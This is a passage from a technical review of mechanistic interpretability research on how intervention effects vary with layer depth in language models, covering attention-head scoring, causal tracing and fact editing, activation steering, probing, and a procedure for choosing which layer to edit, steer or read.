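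φ(j) = u(y) · o(j)

where u(y) is the unembedding vector of the correct answer token and o(j) is what the head writes after reading that position. A head scores highly if it writes towards the answer when it reads the relevant sentence, but not when it reads the rest of the text.

Replacing the query vectors of the 50 highest-scoring heads with averages lowered Qwen3-8B's score for overlap with the correct answers from 0.401 to 0.000, while doing the same to random heads made little difference. The highest-scoring heads were concentrated in late layers in the Qwen3 models and Gemma-3-27B, but more spread out in Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-3.1-32B.

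The score omits any processing between a head and the output. A later attention head may amplify or cancel what an early head writes, or an early head's output may point towards the answer only after a later MLP has transformed it. Gema and colleagues call this a direct-path assumption. The assumption is more accurate for heads near the output, so the score could favour late layers even if early heads mattered just as much.

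The first of two checks used a tuned lens, which is a logit lens with a trained linear map for each layer that converts its states into the form of the final layer's states. In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, most high-scoring heads stayed in layers 35 to 60, and two new ones appeared in layer 11. A linear map can correct for some of what later attention does, but not for the nonlinear steps in MLPs.

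The other check can detect nonlinear effects. Gema and colleagues removed or scrambled the relevant sentence, then restored one head at a time from a normal run. The ten most effective heads were mainly in layers 22–35 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and 35–45 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B. Gema and colleagues take the agreement as confirmation that the late concentration is not an artefact of the direct path.

That conclusion may be too strong, because restoring activations also favours late components. Corrupting one head at a time in a normal run would be a useful third check. The two methods' top ten heads also overlapped by only two in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B, so their results match much better on the region than on individual heads.

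The score may also miss important heads in lower layers. An older method, which looks for heads that attend to the word the model then produces, selected some heads in the early and middle layers of Gemma-3-27B as well as late ones. Disabling its top 50 heads hurt performance more on questions that combine several facts than disabling the new score's top 50 did.

Scores for individual neurons raise the same difficulty. *RACE* (2026) found that high scores became more common with depth in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on both programming and mathematics problems. According to the paper, late neurons would dominate a single ranking, which would confuse a neuron's alignment with its depth. The method therefore ranks neurons within each layer and selects a fixed number from each. This is a sensible way to choose neurons, but it means the selection can't be used as evidence about which layers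 matter most.

### Why the peak need not be at the last layer

Importance can peak before the last layer because many changes need later layers to act on them. If alignment with the output were all that mattered, the peak would usually be at or very near the last layer. For example, an experimenter might change the model's representation of which country a question is about. If the change is made in a middle layer, later layers can use the new country to look up a different capital. If it is made in the last layer, no lookup remains, and the change affects the answer only if the vector for the country happens to align with the output direction for a capital.

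The answer may also be largely fixed before the last layers run. Suppose layer 20 writes information that six later layers each use to add 1 to the logit difference. Removing one of the six lowers the difference by 1, while removing layer 20 lowers it by 6. The late layers are better aligned with the output, but each controls only its own contribution.

Whole-state patching at the last position always ends at full recovery, so these considerations do not apply to it. A late decline in such a sweep must have another cause, such as a score that rewards a mixture of the two prompts' answers, or recovery above 100% in earlier layers.

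The depth at which an answer becomes fixed is hard to determine. Using the logit lens, Hu and colleagues found that predictions mostly settled between 0.75 and 0.97 of total depth. If late interventions weakened because the answer had already settled, their effect should usually start to decline above the middle of the upper-middle band. In LLaMA-2-70b-chat, direct writing by attention also declined only in about the last five layers.

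Some late layers make answers worse. According to *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), earlier work with the logit lens found that when a prompt contained misleading examples, accuracy peaked in intermediate layers and then declined. An intervention just before such a decline could look especially effective because it counteracts the effect of the next layers. When the prompt isn't misleading, the last layers may mainly sharpen a prediction, as Lad and colleagues propose.

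Self-repair could push the peak of an ablation sweep upwards for a reason unrelated to alignment. In *The Hydra Effect*, most of the compensation among attention layers came from a single layer higher than the ablated one (layer 20 in the examples), while the direct effects of the other attention layers hardly changed. Ablation would therefore understate the importance of layers below the compensating one, while layers above it would have no such backup.

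In protein models that do not generate their output in sequence, Siji and colleagues found a region of weak effects among the early layers as well as one among the late layers. The stronger effects were therefore somewhere in between, but the study measured each layer's influence on later layers rather than on the output.

### Interventions on the question and on the answer

*Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* comes closest to testing output-nearness directly. In it, Haim and McNamee asked Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as which month comes four months after May. They used 144 prompts each for months and hours, and 49 for weekdays. Accuracy ranged from 59% for Mistral on weekdays to 95% for Llama on months and hours.

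In one intervention, Haim and McNamee edited the model's internal states for words in the question. At a given layer, they averaged the states of the token "May" across prompts, did the same for "June", and added the June average minus the May average to the residual stream at the token "May". If the model used the altered state, its answer should move one month later. They also did this for the token that gives the interval.

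The other intervention changed the answer. They grouped prompts by the model's prediction, averaged the last token's states within each group, and added the difference between two groups' averages to the last token's state. They scored both interventions by how far the logit difference moved from the old answer towards the new one.

Changes to the question had their main effect in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and changes to the answer in roughly the last third. The shift was sharp, and at about two-thirds of depth it would be near layer 21 of 32 in Llama and Mistral and near layer 19 of 28 in Qwen. Haim and McNamee took the crossing to be the intermediate layer where the effects of changing the interval and changing the answer were closest. With a slightly different method, the estimates for the three tasks agreed to within 2.5% of depth, less than one layer in all three models.

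The crossing is consistent with output-nearness, but the set-up would produce a similar crossing anyway. As with whole-state patching, the procedure fixes the endpoints. All the prompts for a task end in the same word, "is", so the curve for changes at the last token has to start at zero. The curve for changes at the month token has to end at zero. The experiment does measure the depth and sharpness of the crossing, but these may reflect where the information moves to the last token more than where states take on output form. A crossing between two average curves also isn't a peak in either of them.

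In the same study, Haim and McNamee got more direct evidence about direction by comparing pairs of states from 1,000 Wikipedia passages. In early layers, the angle between two states had no relation to how different the model's predictions were. A clear positive correlation appeared at about the depth where changes to the answer began to work, and it did not appear consistently when they shuffled the words.

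A further experiment changed direction and length separately. Rotating the last token's state to the average direction for another answer, without changing its length, worked well in the late layers. Changing only the length, to match the average for another answer, had no systematic effect at any depth. This is good evidence that late steering works through direction, and it counts against the idea that it works only because late vectors are longer.

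This result is weaker evidence against accumulation. The final normalisation removes the length of the last state, so changing only that length could not alter the prediction much even in principle. In earlier layers, a state's length matters relative to what later layers add, but the average states for "May" and "June" are probably about equally long. If so, the intervention hardly changed anything, and we can infer little from a null result about the much larger growth in length between early and late layers.

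Changing only the direction of the month or interval token's state had little effect in any layer. This is puzzling because each sublayer normalises its input, so in the earliest layers, turning the state for "May" to point in the direction for "June" should be almost the same as changing the word. The result should be explained before it is used to argue that early layers do not encode information in directions.

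In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar handover while intervening only at the last token, which removes the difference in position that complicates the other study. Each prompt gives one interval and the start of another of the same length, and the model has to complete the second. For example, if a conference runs from January 13 to March 13 and the second interval starts on May 13, the next word should be "July".

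Call the three given months A, B and C. The model has to work out the interval B − A, which the prompt never states, and add it to C. Arora and colleagues ran every combination of months and split the last token's state into parts. If μ is the average state over all combinations, and h(A) and h(B) are the separate effects of the first two months, the part that depends on A and B jointly is

h(AB) = (average over C of the state) − μ − h(A) − h(B)

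A similar subtraction leaves a part that depends on all three months together, which is where a representation of the answer has to be.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the joint effect of A and B did the most damage at layers 15–17 (relative depth 0.47–0.53), while removing the three-month part began to hurt sharply around layer 18 (0.56). Steering showed the same division, with shifts to the interval working best at layers 15–17 and shifts to the answer working from layer 18 onwards. The order was the same in the other six models, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, although the change was more gradual in the Gemma models.

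The interval's importance clearly peaks partway through the network. Removing it too early has little effect, presumably because later attention can collect the months again from their own tokens. Removing it too late also has little effect, because the model has already used it. The answer's representation, by contrast, becomes important just above the midpoint and stays important, so a sweep that tests it would show a plateau. An experimenter may therefore find a peak or a plateau depending on whether the intervention changes the interval or the answer.

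The handover in Llama-3.1-8B came at about 0.56 of the model's depth here and about 0.67 in Haim and McNamee's work. The tasks differ, and the crossing point also depends on the heights of the two curves. The difference is a reason not to treat either figure as a fixed boundary in the model.

Arora and colleagues also found that the model became more accurate when they kept only the average state and the three-month part in later layers. They suggest that the other parts interfere with the answer in the last few layers, which would be another case of late computation doing some harm.

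### How the two explanations could combine

Accumulation alone predicts a rise towards the output, and so does alignment. Either could give an interior peak if something else reduced the effect of late changes. The following illustration is invented and does not come from any experiment. Let x be relative depth, and suppose that the information available in the stream grows as x⁴ while the remaining influence of a change falls as (1 − x)². The effect of an intervention is then proportional to

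f(x) = x⁴(1 − x)²

The effect is zero at both ends and peaks where the proportional gain from more information equals the proportional loss of influence. Solving 4/x = 2/(1 − x) gives a relative depth of x = 2/3.

Multiplying f(x) by 105 makes the area under it equal 1. It is then a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 3, whose mean is 5/8, or 0.625. Its skewness is

2(3 − 5)√9 / (10√15) = −0.31

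The result has one peak in the upper-middle band and a longer tail towards the early layers. The two tendencies are therefore enough to produce the claimed shape, but this is not evidence that they do so in real models, because the exponents were free choices. With exponents p and q, the peak is at p/(p + q), so choosing different exponents can move it to any depth.

The simplest assumptions are that every layer adds an equal share of information and takes away an equal share of the remaining influence. Both exponents are then 1, so the curve is symmetrical and peaks at 0.5 rather than in the upper-middle layers. A peak at 0.67 requires information to build up faster than influence runs out, for instance because the later layers turn the information into a more usable form. Output-nearness would give a reason for this faster build-up, but one would still have to measure it.

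The curve also describes average importance across layers, not a histogram of peak layers. If every input followed it exactly, all of them would peak at 0.67, so the histogram can have a tail only if inputs differ. Suppose q stays at 2 and equal numbers of inputs have p = 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The peaks are then at 0.50, 0.60, 0.67, 0.71 and 0.75, and their skewness is −0.51. The early tail is longer because each equal increase in p moves the peak by less than the one before. As with the effect of a limited range of layers, the sign of the skewness is weak evidence of what causes the peak.

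### Experiments that would separate them

The two explanations make different predictions about what happens to the late advantage when an experimenter changes one part of the set-up.

| Test | If accumulation is responsible | If output-nearness is responsible | Done so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rescale each patched state so that its length, relative to what later layers add, is the same at every depth | The late advantage shrinks | The late advantage remains, because directions do not change | In part: Haim and McNamee changed length alone, probably by small amounts |
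| Hold later contributions fixed while patching the whole state | The effect rises steadily from the first layers | The effect stays near zero, then rises steeply where layers write towards the answer | Only indirectly, through direct logit attribution |
| Let later layers read earlier outputs separately | Whole-state patching loses some of its late advantage | The late advantage mostly remains | Researchers have skipped, swapped and removed layers in such models, but have not run this patching test |
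| Patch one layer's contribution at a time | No general rise with depth | Later contributions have larger effects, up to the last few layers | Yes, with mixed results |

On rescaling, the amplification experiments by Yuan and colleagues fit both explanations. They show that the relative length of the stream affects the output, but also that a state already close to the answer benefits more from amplification.

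The second test has a simple mathematical form. Let c(j) be layer j's contribution at the last position in the original run and c*(j) its contribution in the run that supplies the patch. If the two prompts end in the same token and all contributions above layer k stay fixed, copying the state after layer k changes the logit difference by approximately

E(k) = [u(r) − u(r′)] · Σ [c*(j) − c(j)] / σ, summed over layers up to k

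This is a running total of differences in direct contributions. If every layer contributed equally, it would rise in a straight line. Campbell and colleagues' results suggest that it stays nearly flat for the first half of the network and rises mainly between layers 45 and 75, as output-nearness predicts. The comparison is imperfect because they measured only attention, and measured each run separately instead of the difference between runs.

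Under both explanations, the highest value should be at or near the last layer when later layers are held fixed. If an ordinary sweep peaks in the upper-middle layers but a sweep with later layers fixed does not, the later layers' responses must be causing the interior peak. Holding those layers fixed also prevents self-repair, in which later layers make up for the loss of an earlier one, so the test would show how much self-repair contributes to a middle layer's apparent weakness.

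Changing the residual connection is the most demanding test because it requires training new models. It also requires checking that the new design works as intended. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (2026) examined a model with several parallel streams and found that most of its features were concentrated in one of them from layer 4 onwards. Such a model may behave much like one with a single stream. If it does, an unchanged peak would not be evidence against accumulation.

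Patching contributions has given the most informative results so far. Attention peaked at a relative depth of 0.67 in the factual-recall experiments by Meng and colleagues, and at 0.75 in a 12-layer model that had to choose the right name. Accumulation does not easily explain these peaks, because the patches replaced only some of the terms in the sum. But attention peaked at 0.44 for negation and at 0.24 to 0.29 for instructed lying, and output-nearness does not explain these earlier peaks either. In each case, attention seems to peak where it moves or changes the information that decides the answer, and that depth varies with the task.

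Deng and colleagues attribute the late peak for physical objects in their steering experiments to the network continuously accumulating and refining a concept across layers. But steering does not overwrite what has accumulated, so the added vector's closeness to the output explains a late peak at least as easily. Measuring the cosine between each layer's steering vector and the unembedding vectors for the object's name would test this with little compute.

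These experiments mostly average over inputs, while the original claim is about the peak layer of each input. A more direct comparison would be to patch both the whole state and each contribution on the same inputs and record both peak layers for each input. If accumulation causes the upper-middle peak, the peak should appear in the histogram for whole states but not in the histogram for contributions. If output-nearness causes it, both histograms should skew towards later layers, and inputs whose contributions turn towards the answer at a higher layer should also have later peaks.

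## Choosing a layer to edit, steer or read

An importance profile is most useful for choosing which layer to change or monitor when the planned use closely matches the experiment that produced the profile. If skipping layer 20 ruins a model's arithmetic, an engineer who prunes the model should keep that layer. The same profile doesn't directly show where to rewrite a fact, add a steering vector or train a probe, because each of these uses the layer in a different way.

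### Editing a stored fact

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide which MLP sublayer their editing method, ROME, should rewrite. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether tracing was a good guide in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, could complete correctly, and traced each one through the MLP sublayers. They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, editing at nine layers in turn.

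The strength of a fact's tracing effect was almost unrelated to the success of the edit. If tracing found the right place to edit, edits should have worked best where the effect was strong. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was near zero. In a regression, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

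ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance behind the 94.7% figure probably came from failures at layer 28. An editor could therefore use nearly any other layer. Tracing located some facts at layers 1–3 and others at layers 16–20 (relative depths of 0.57 to 0.71), yet editing layer 6 with ROME usually works for such facts. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit at one of them can override what the others contribute.

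They also tried editing tasks that are closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or forcing the right answer from a prompt with noise added to the subject. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variance. Tracing was still useful for choosing the token, since ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject, where tracing had found a strong effect.

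Later work mostly agrees, with exceptions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeats the comparison in two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Across the layers of LLaDA, tracing scores and editing success had a correlation of 0.98. In Dream the correlation was 0.33, because edits continued to work in layers above those where tracing found an effect. Gradient attribution and MLP removal gave similar results to tracing in both models, so locating the fact with either of them would not have helped. An engineer can only find out whether tracing predicts editing success in their model by testing edits across its layers, which makes the tracing unnecessary.

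*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that some kinds of localisation do help. Its edits were more robust when they targeted the components that supply a fact than when they targeted those with a large direct effect on the output. The latter mostly turn knowledge already in the residual stream into an answer, so a differently worded question can still retrieve the fact after they are edited. This supports studying the mechanism, but gives little support to picking the layer where a curve peaks.

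That highest point can also move when only the wording changes. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to layers 16, 12 and 20 with three different prompts. For the Space Needle and Seattle, two wordings gave layers 18 and 14. These are only a few examples, but a shift of eight layers is too large to ignore when editing a single layer. *Moir* (2026) still uses tracing to choose where to edit, but selects the block of six neighbouring layers with the highest total effect, which should be less sensitive to such shifts.

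Choosing a separate layer for each fact may not be worth the effort. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used a revised version of ROME to edit facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. Editing each fact at its own best layer was usually only slightly more accurate than using the single layer that worked best on average. The difference was largest on a set of biographical facts, where the fixed layer scored 82.6% in GPT-2 XL and 85.4% in Gemma, compared with 89.0% and 93.0% for the best layer per fact. The layer chosen by causal tracing scored only 68.9% and 68.2%. The per-fact figures are upper bounds, since they rely on trying every layer and keeping the best result.

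### Where steering works best

In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) tested steering at every layer of seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions, with the aim of making them use analogies in explanations. At each layer, Xu computed the difference in mean activations between requests for an analogy and requests for a technical explanation, then added it while the model answered a plain request. Another language model rated the answers to 100 prompts from 1 to 5 on analogy quality, fluency and relevance, and Xu chose the layer with the highest harmonic mean of the three ratings.

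| Model | Layers | Best layer, base version (relative depth) | Best layer, instruction-tuned version (relative depth) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 2 (0.08) | 9 (0.35) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 5 (0.12) | 18 (0.43) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | 0 (0.00) | 16 (0.35) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 15 (0.47) | 11 (0.34) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 18 (0.64) | 18 (0.64) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 29 (0.60) | 24 (0.50) |
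| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 45 (0.70) | 25 (0.39) |

Of the seven instruction-tuned models, five peaked below the midpoint, one exactly at it, and only Qwen2.5 7B clearly above it. All three base Qwen models peaked in the upper-middle band. The very early peaks in the base Gemma models mean almost nothing, because no layer scored above 1.88 out of 5.

Even where steering worked, the peak effect was sometimes small. On 300 new prompts, steering raised Gemma 2 9B's score from 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of the same length left it at about 3.22. The gain in the instruction-tuned Llama model was only 0.15, so the position of its peak is less certain. Asking for an analogy worked better than steering in every model.

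Xu also recorded the depth where the steering vector's direction stops changing much between layers, and describes the best layers as close to that point. The paper's figures fit this description poorly for the instruction-tuned models, where the best layer was 6 to 21 layers lower. The direction settled at relative depths of 0.52 to 0.86. An engineer who used this depth as a guide would have steered mostly in the upper-middle layers and missed the best ones. These results cover a single behaviour, and another might peak elsewhere in the same models.

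Results also vary widely when the vector comes from activation patching. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested two methods that replace the worked examples in a prompt with a vector. A task vector is the residual stream at one layer, copied from a prompt with examples into one without. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, added to the residual stream at one layer. The tests covered up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and 11 simple tasks such as giving antonyms or capital cities.

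Task vectors recovered at least 90% of the accuracy achieved with five worked examples in only 35% of the combinations of model and task. Function vectors did so in 20% of combinations with the original settings and 52% after a search over the number of heads and the strength. These figures are generous because they use the best layer for each combination, and that layer varied widely with both model and task. Some models did not respond at any layer. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in features such as the number of layers, the number of heads and vocabulary size, but found no clear pattern.

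Noise accounts for some of the scatter. The function-vector tests used 50 word pairs per task, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. But noise of that size can't explain why a method works in one model and fails at every layer of another.

### Choosing layers per input or by geometry

*Where to Steer* had shown that choosing the steering layer separately for each input could bring large gains. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, extended this to steering several layers at once. They trained a small network to rank the layers from the text of the prompt, and tested it on yes-or-no questions about six personality traits. They measured how much steering raised the probability of the answer that matched the trait. The averages below leave out inputs where that probability was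 already at least 99%.

Choosing three layers for each input raised the probability by 26.3 percentage points in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 22.6 for the best fixed set of three from the training data. In Aya-Expanse-8B, the gains were nearly equal, at 13.8 and 13.4 points.

A simpler method did about as well. Nelwan and Wicaksono chose one fixed set of three layers for questions where "yes" matched the trait and another for questions where "no" did, then trained a classifier to predict which set to use. The per-input ranking beat this method in only 4 of 12 comparisons on Llama and none of 12 on Aya. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing which answer to push towards. But finding the two sets took 155 times as many runs as training the ranker. With the same number of runs, the two-set method still did better in every comparison on Aya but did worse in 8 of 12 on Llama.

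This is partly because neighbouring layers can substitute for one another. In both models, the effective layers were in a middle band where the steering vectors pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.65 in Llama and 0.61 in Aya. When several layers have nearly the same effect, finding the best one helps little.

*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) chooses layers without any test runs. For each example, it takes the difference between the activations for an answer that matches the trait and one that does not. Each difference is a point in a high-dimensional space, and a layer's score is the total length of the shortest network of straight lines connecting these points. A layer therefore scores highly when the differences vary a lot between examples.

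Steering adds only the average difference, so it isn't obvious why more variation should be better. Nguyen and colleagues prove that increasing the variation raises their score and lowers a common measure of how well the two groups separate. The two measures can therefore rank layers in opposite orders, but the proof doesn't show which order is better for steering.

TOPOSTEER's experimental results are mixed. The main comparison was with LayerNavigator, which favours layers where the two groups separate well and the differences point the same way. Across five models, with one, two or three steered layers, the basic version of TOPOSTEER did better in seven of the 15 comparisons, worse in seven and equally well in one. A variant that first rescales every difference to the same length did better in ten and worse in four.

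The variant's layers also beat randomly chosen ones in 13 of 15 comparisons, often narrowly. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering one random layer raised the average probability of the matching answer from 85.2% to 85.6%, and steering the variant's choice raised it to 85.7%. The largest gains were in Qwen2.5-3B, where steering three random layers gave 61.6% and steering the variant's three gave 79.7%.

Results on Qwen2.5-3B also count against choosing layers by a rule of thumb about depth. For the trait of conscientiousness, LayerNavigator picked layers 21–23 of 36, in the upper-middle band, and the probability of the matching answer was 51.6%. The TOPOSTEER variant picked the last three layers, 33–35, and reached 84.9%.

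Nguyen and colleagues also ran Nelwan and Wicaksono's method, which learns from labelled test runs. It averaged 81.3% over the five models, against 78.9% for the basic version of TOPOSTEER. The rescaled variant averaged about 81.5%, but it trailed the test-based method on every model except Qwen2.5-3B. The test-based method took an average of 15.9 minutes per model for all six traits, compared with 8.4 for TOPOSTEER, so anyone who already has labelled examples would save only about 7.5 minutes per model by skipping the tests.

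### Reading a layer

A good layer for monitoring can be a poor one for changing behaviour. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* trained a linear classifier at each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to separate one-digit from two-digit numbers, then added the classifier's direction to the residual stream while the model compared two numbers. The paper calls this patching, but it is a form of steering. The effect on the model's confidence was about 35 times larger at layer 5 than at layer 16, even though the boundary between the two groups is geometrically clearer in the later layers.

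The random controls suggest that the real contrast between layers 5 and 16 is smaller. Random directions also had about a fifth as much effect at layer 16 as at layer 5, perhaps because the same push matters less when the residual stream vector is longer. The number direction had 70 times the effect of a random one at layer 5 and 11 times at layer 16, so layer 5 still leads by a factor of about 6.5. The same kind of push also raised confidence at layer 5 but lowered it at layer 8.

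The classifier's accuracy would not have helped to choose between these layers, because it was perfect throughout the middle and later ones. The classifier had to separate only 17 averaged vectors, each with thousands of dimensions, which a linear classifier can nearly always do. Accuracy on new inputs is a much better guide to choosing a layer for a monitor.

Reading a model's provisional answers at an earlier layer is no more reliable. DoLa, a method for making answers more factual, compares the final prediction with a logit-lens prediction from an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has risen. Da Silva and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy at choosing the single correct answer rose in two of ten models, stayed the same in five and fell in three. In many of the models, the probabilities of correct and incorrect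 answers jumped at the same layer, so the earlier layers gave DoLa little information for telling them apart.

Engineers also read layers to find harmful training data. Influence functions estimate how much a training example helped or hurt a model by comparing the gradients it produces with those from validation examples. Using every layer takes a lot of computation, so Vitel and Chhabra (*First is Not Really Better Than Last*, 2025) tested which layers are most useful. They added wrong labels to eight language-understanding datasets, fine-tuned four models on them, and scored each training example using only one part of the model. They then removed the 30% of examples with the lowest scores, retrained the model and measured its accuracy.

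Early and middle attention layers usually worked best, and the output head (the final classification layer) usually worked worst. In Mistral 7B, layers 8–15 of 32 gave the best results, closely followed by layers 0–7. The two exceptions were RoBERTa-Large, an encoder model in which the last six layers did best, and Llama-3.2 1B, in which no choice of layer beat removing examples at random. Earlier research on smaller models had recommended the word embeddings.

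The ranking also depended on how the scores were combined. For one influence method, the output head in Mistral 7B ranked 12th when the scores were averaged, but joint first when each validation example instead counted as a vote for the training examples ranked lowest for it. The head's gradients evidently contained useful information that averaging had hidden.

### A procedure for choosing a layer

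A layer can rank first in a sweep, and even control the behaviour well, without being special. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied the 16 attention heads in Alpaca-7B whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding simple difference-of-means vectors at these heads made the model more truthful, and doing the same at 16 random heads had much less effect. But when they optimised the edit for each set, the random heads worked about as well as the chosen ones and nearly matched fine-tuning the whole model. So did five of 24 single heads picked at random. The first comparison therefore showed only that the simple vectors suited the chosen heads.

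The following steps take little computing time for most open models:

1. Fix the purpose and the score before looking at any layer. For an edit, the score should cover reworded questions and related facts that ought to stay the same. For steering, it should cover full written answers if users will see them, since a change in the probability of "yes" may not carry over.
2. Run the intended edit, steering vector or probe at every layer, including the first and last few. Choose the layer on one set of inputs and measure its performance on another, as Xu did with 100 prompts for choosing and 300 for testing.
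3. Report the spread over inputs as well as the average. Count how many inputs do best at each layer, and how much they lose at the fixed one. If the loss is small, as Datta and colleagues found for most edits, a fixed layer is enough.
4. Compare the chosen layer with several random ones, and tune the intervention equally carefully at each. If the random layers do as well, the choice of layer doesn't matter much for this purpose.
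5. Repeat the sweep for every model, including each fine-tuned version. Instruction tuning moved the causal-tracing peak in Qwen3 from layer 8 to layer 14, according to *Moir*, and moved the best steering layer in Qwen2.5 32B from 45 to 25.
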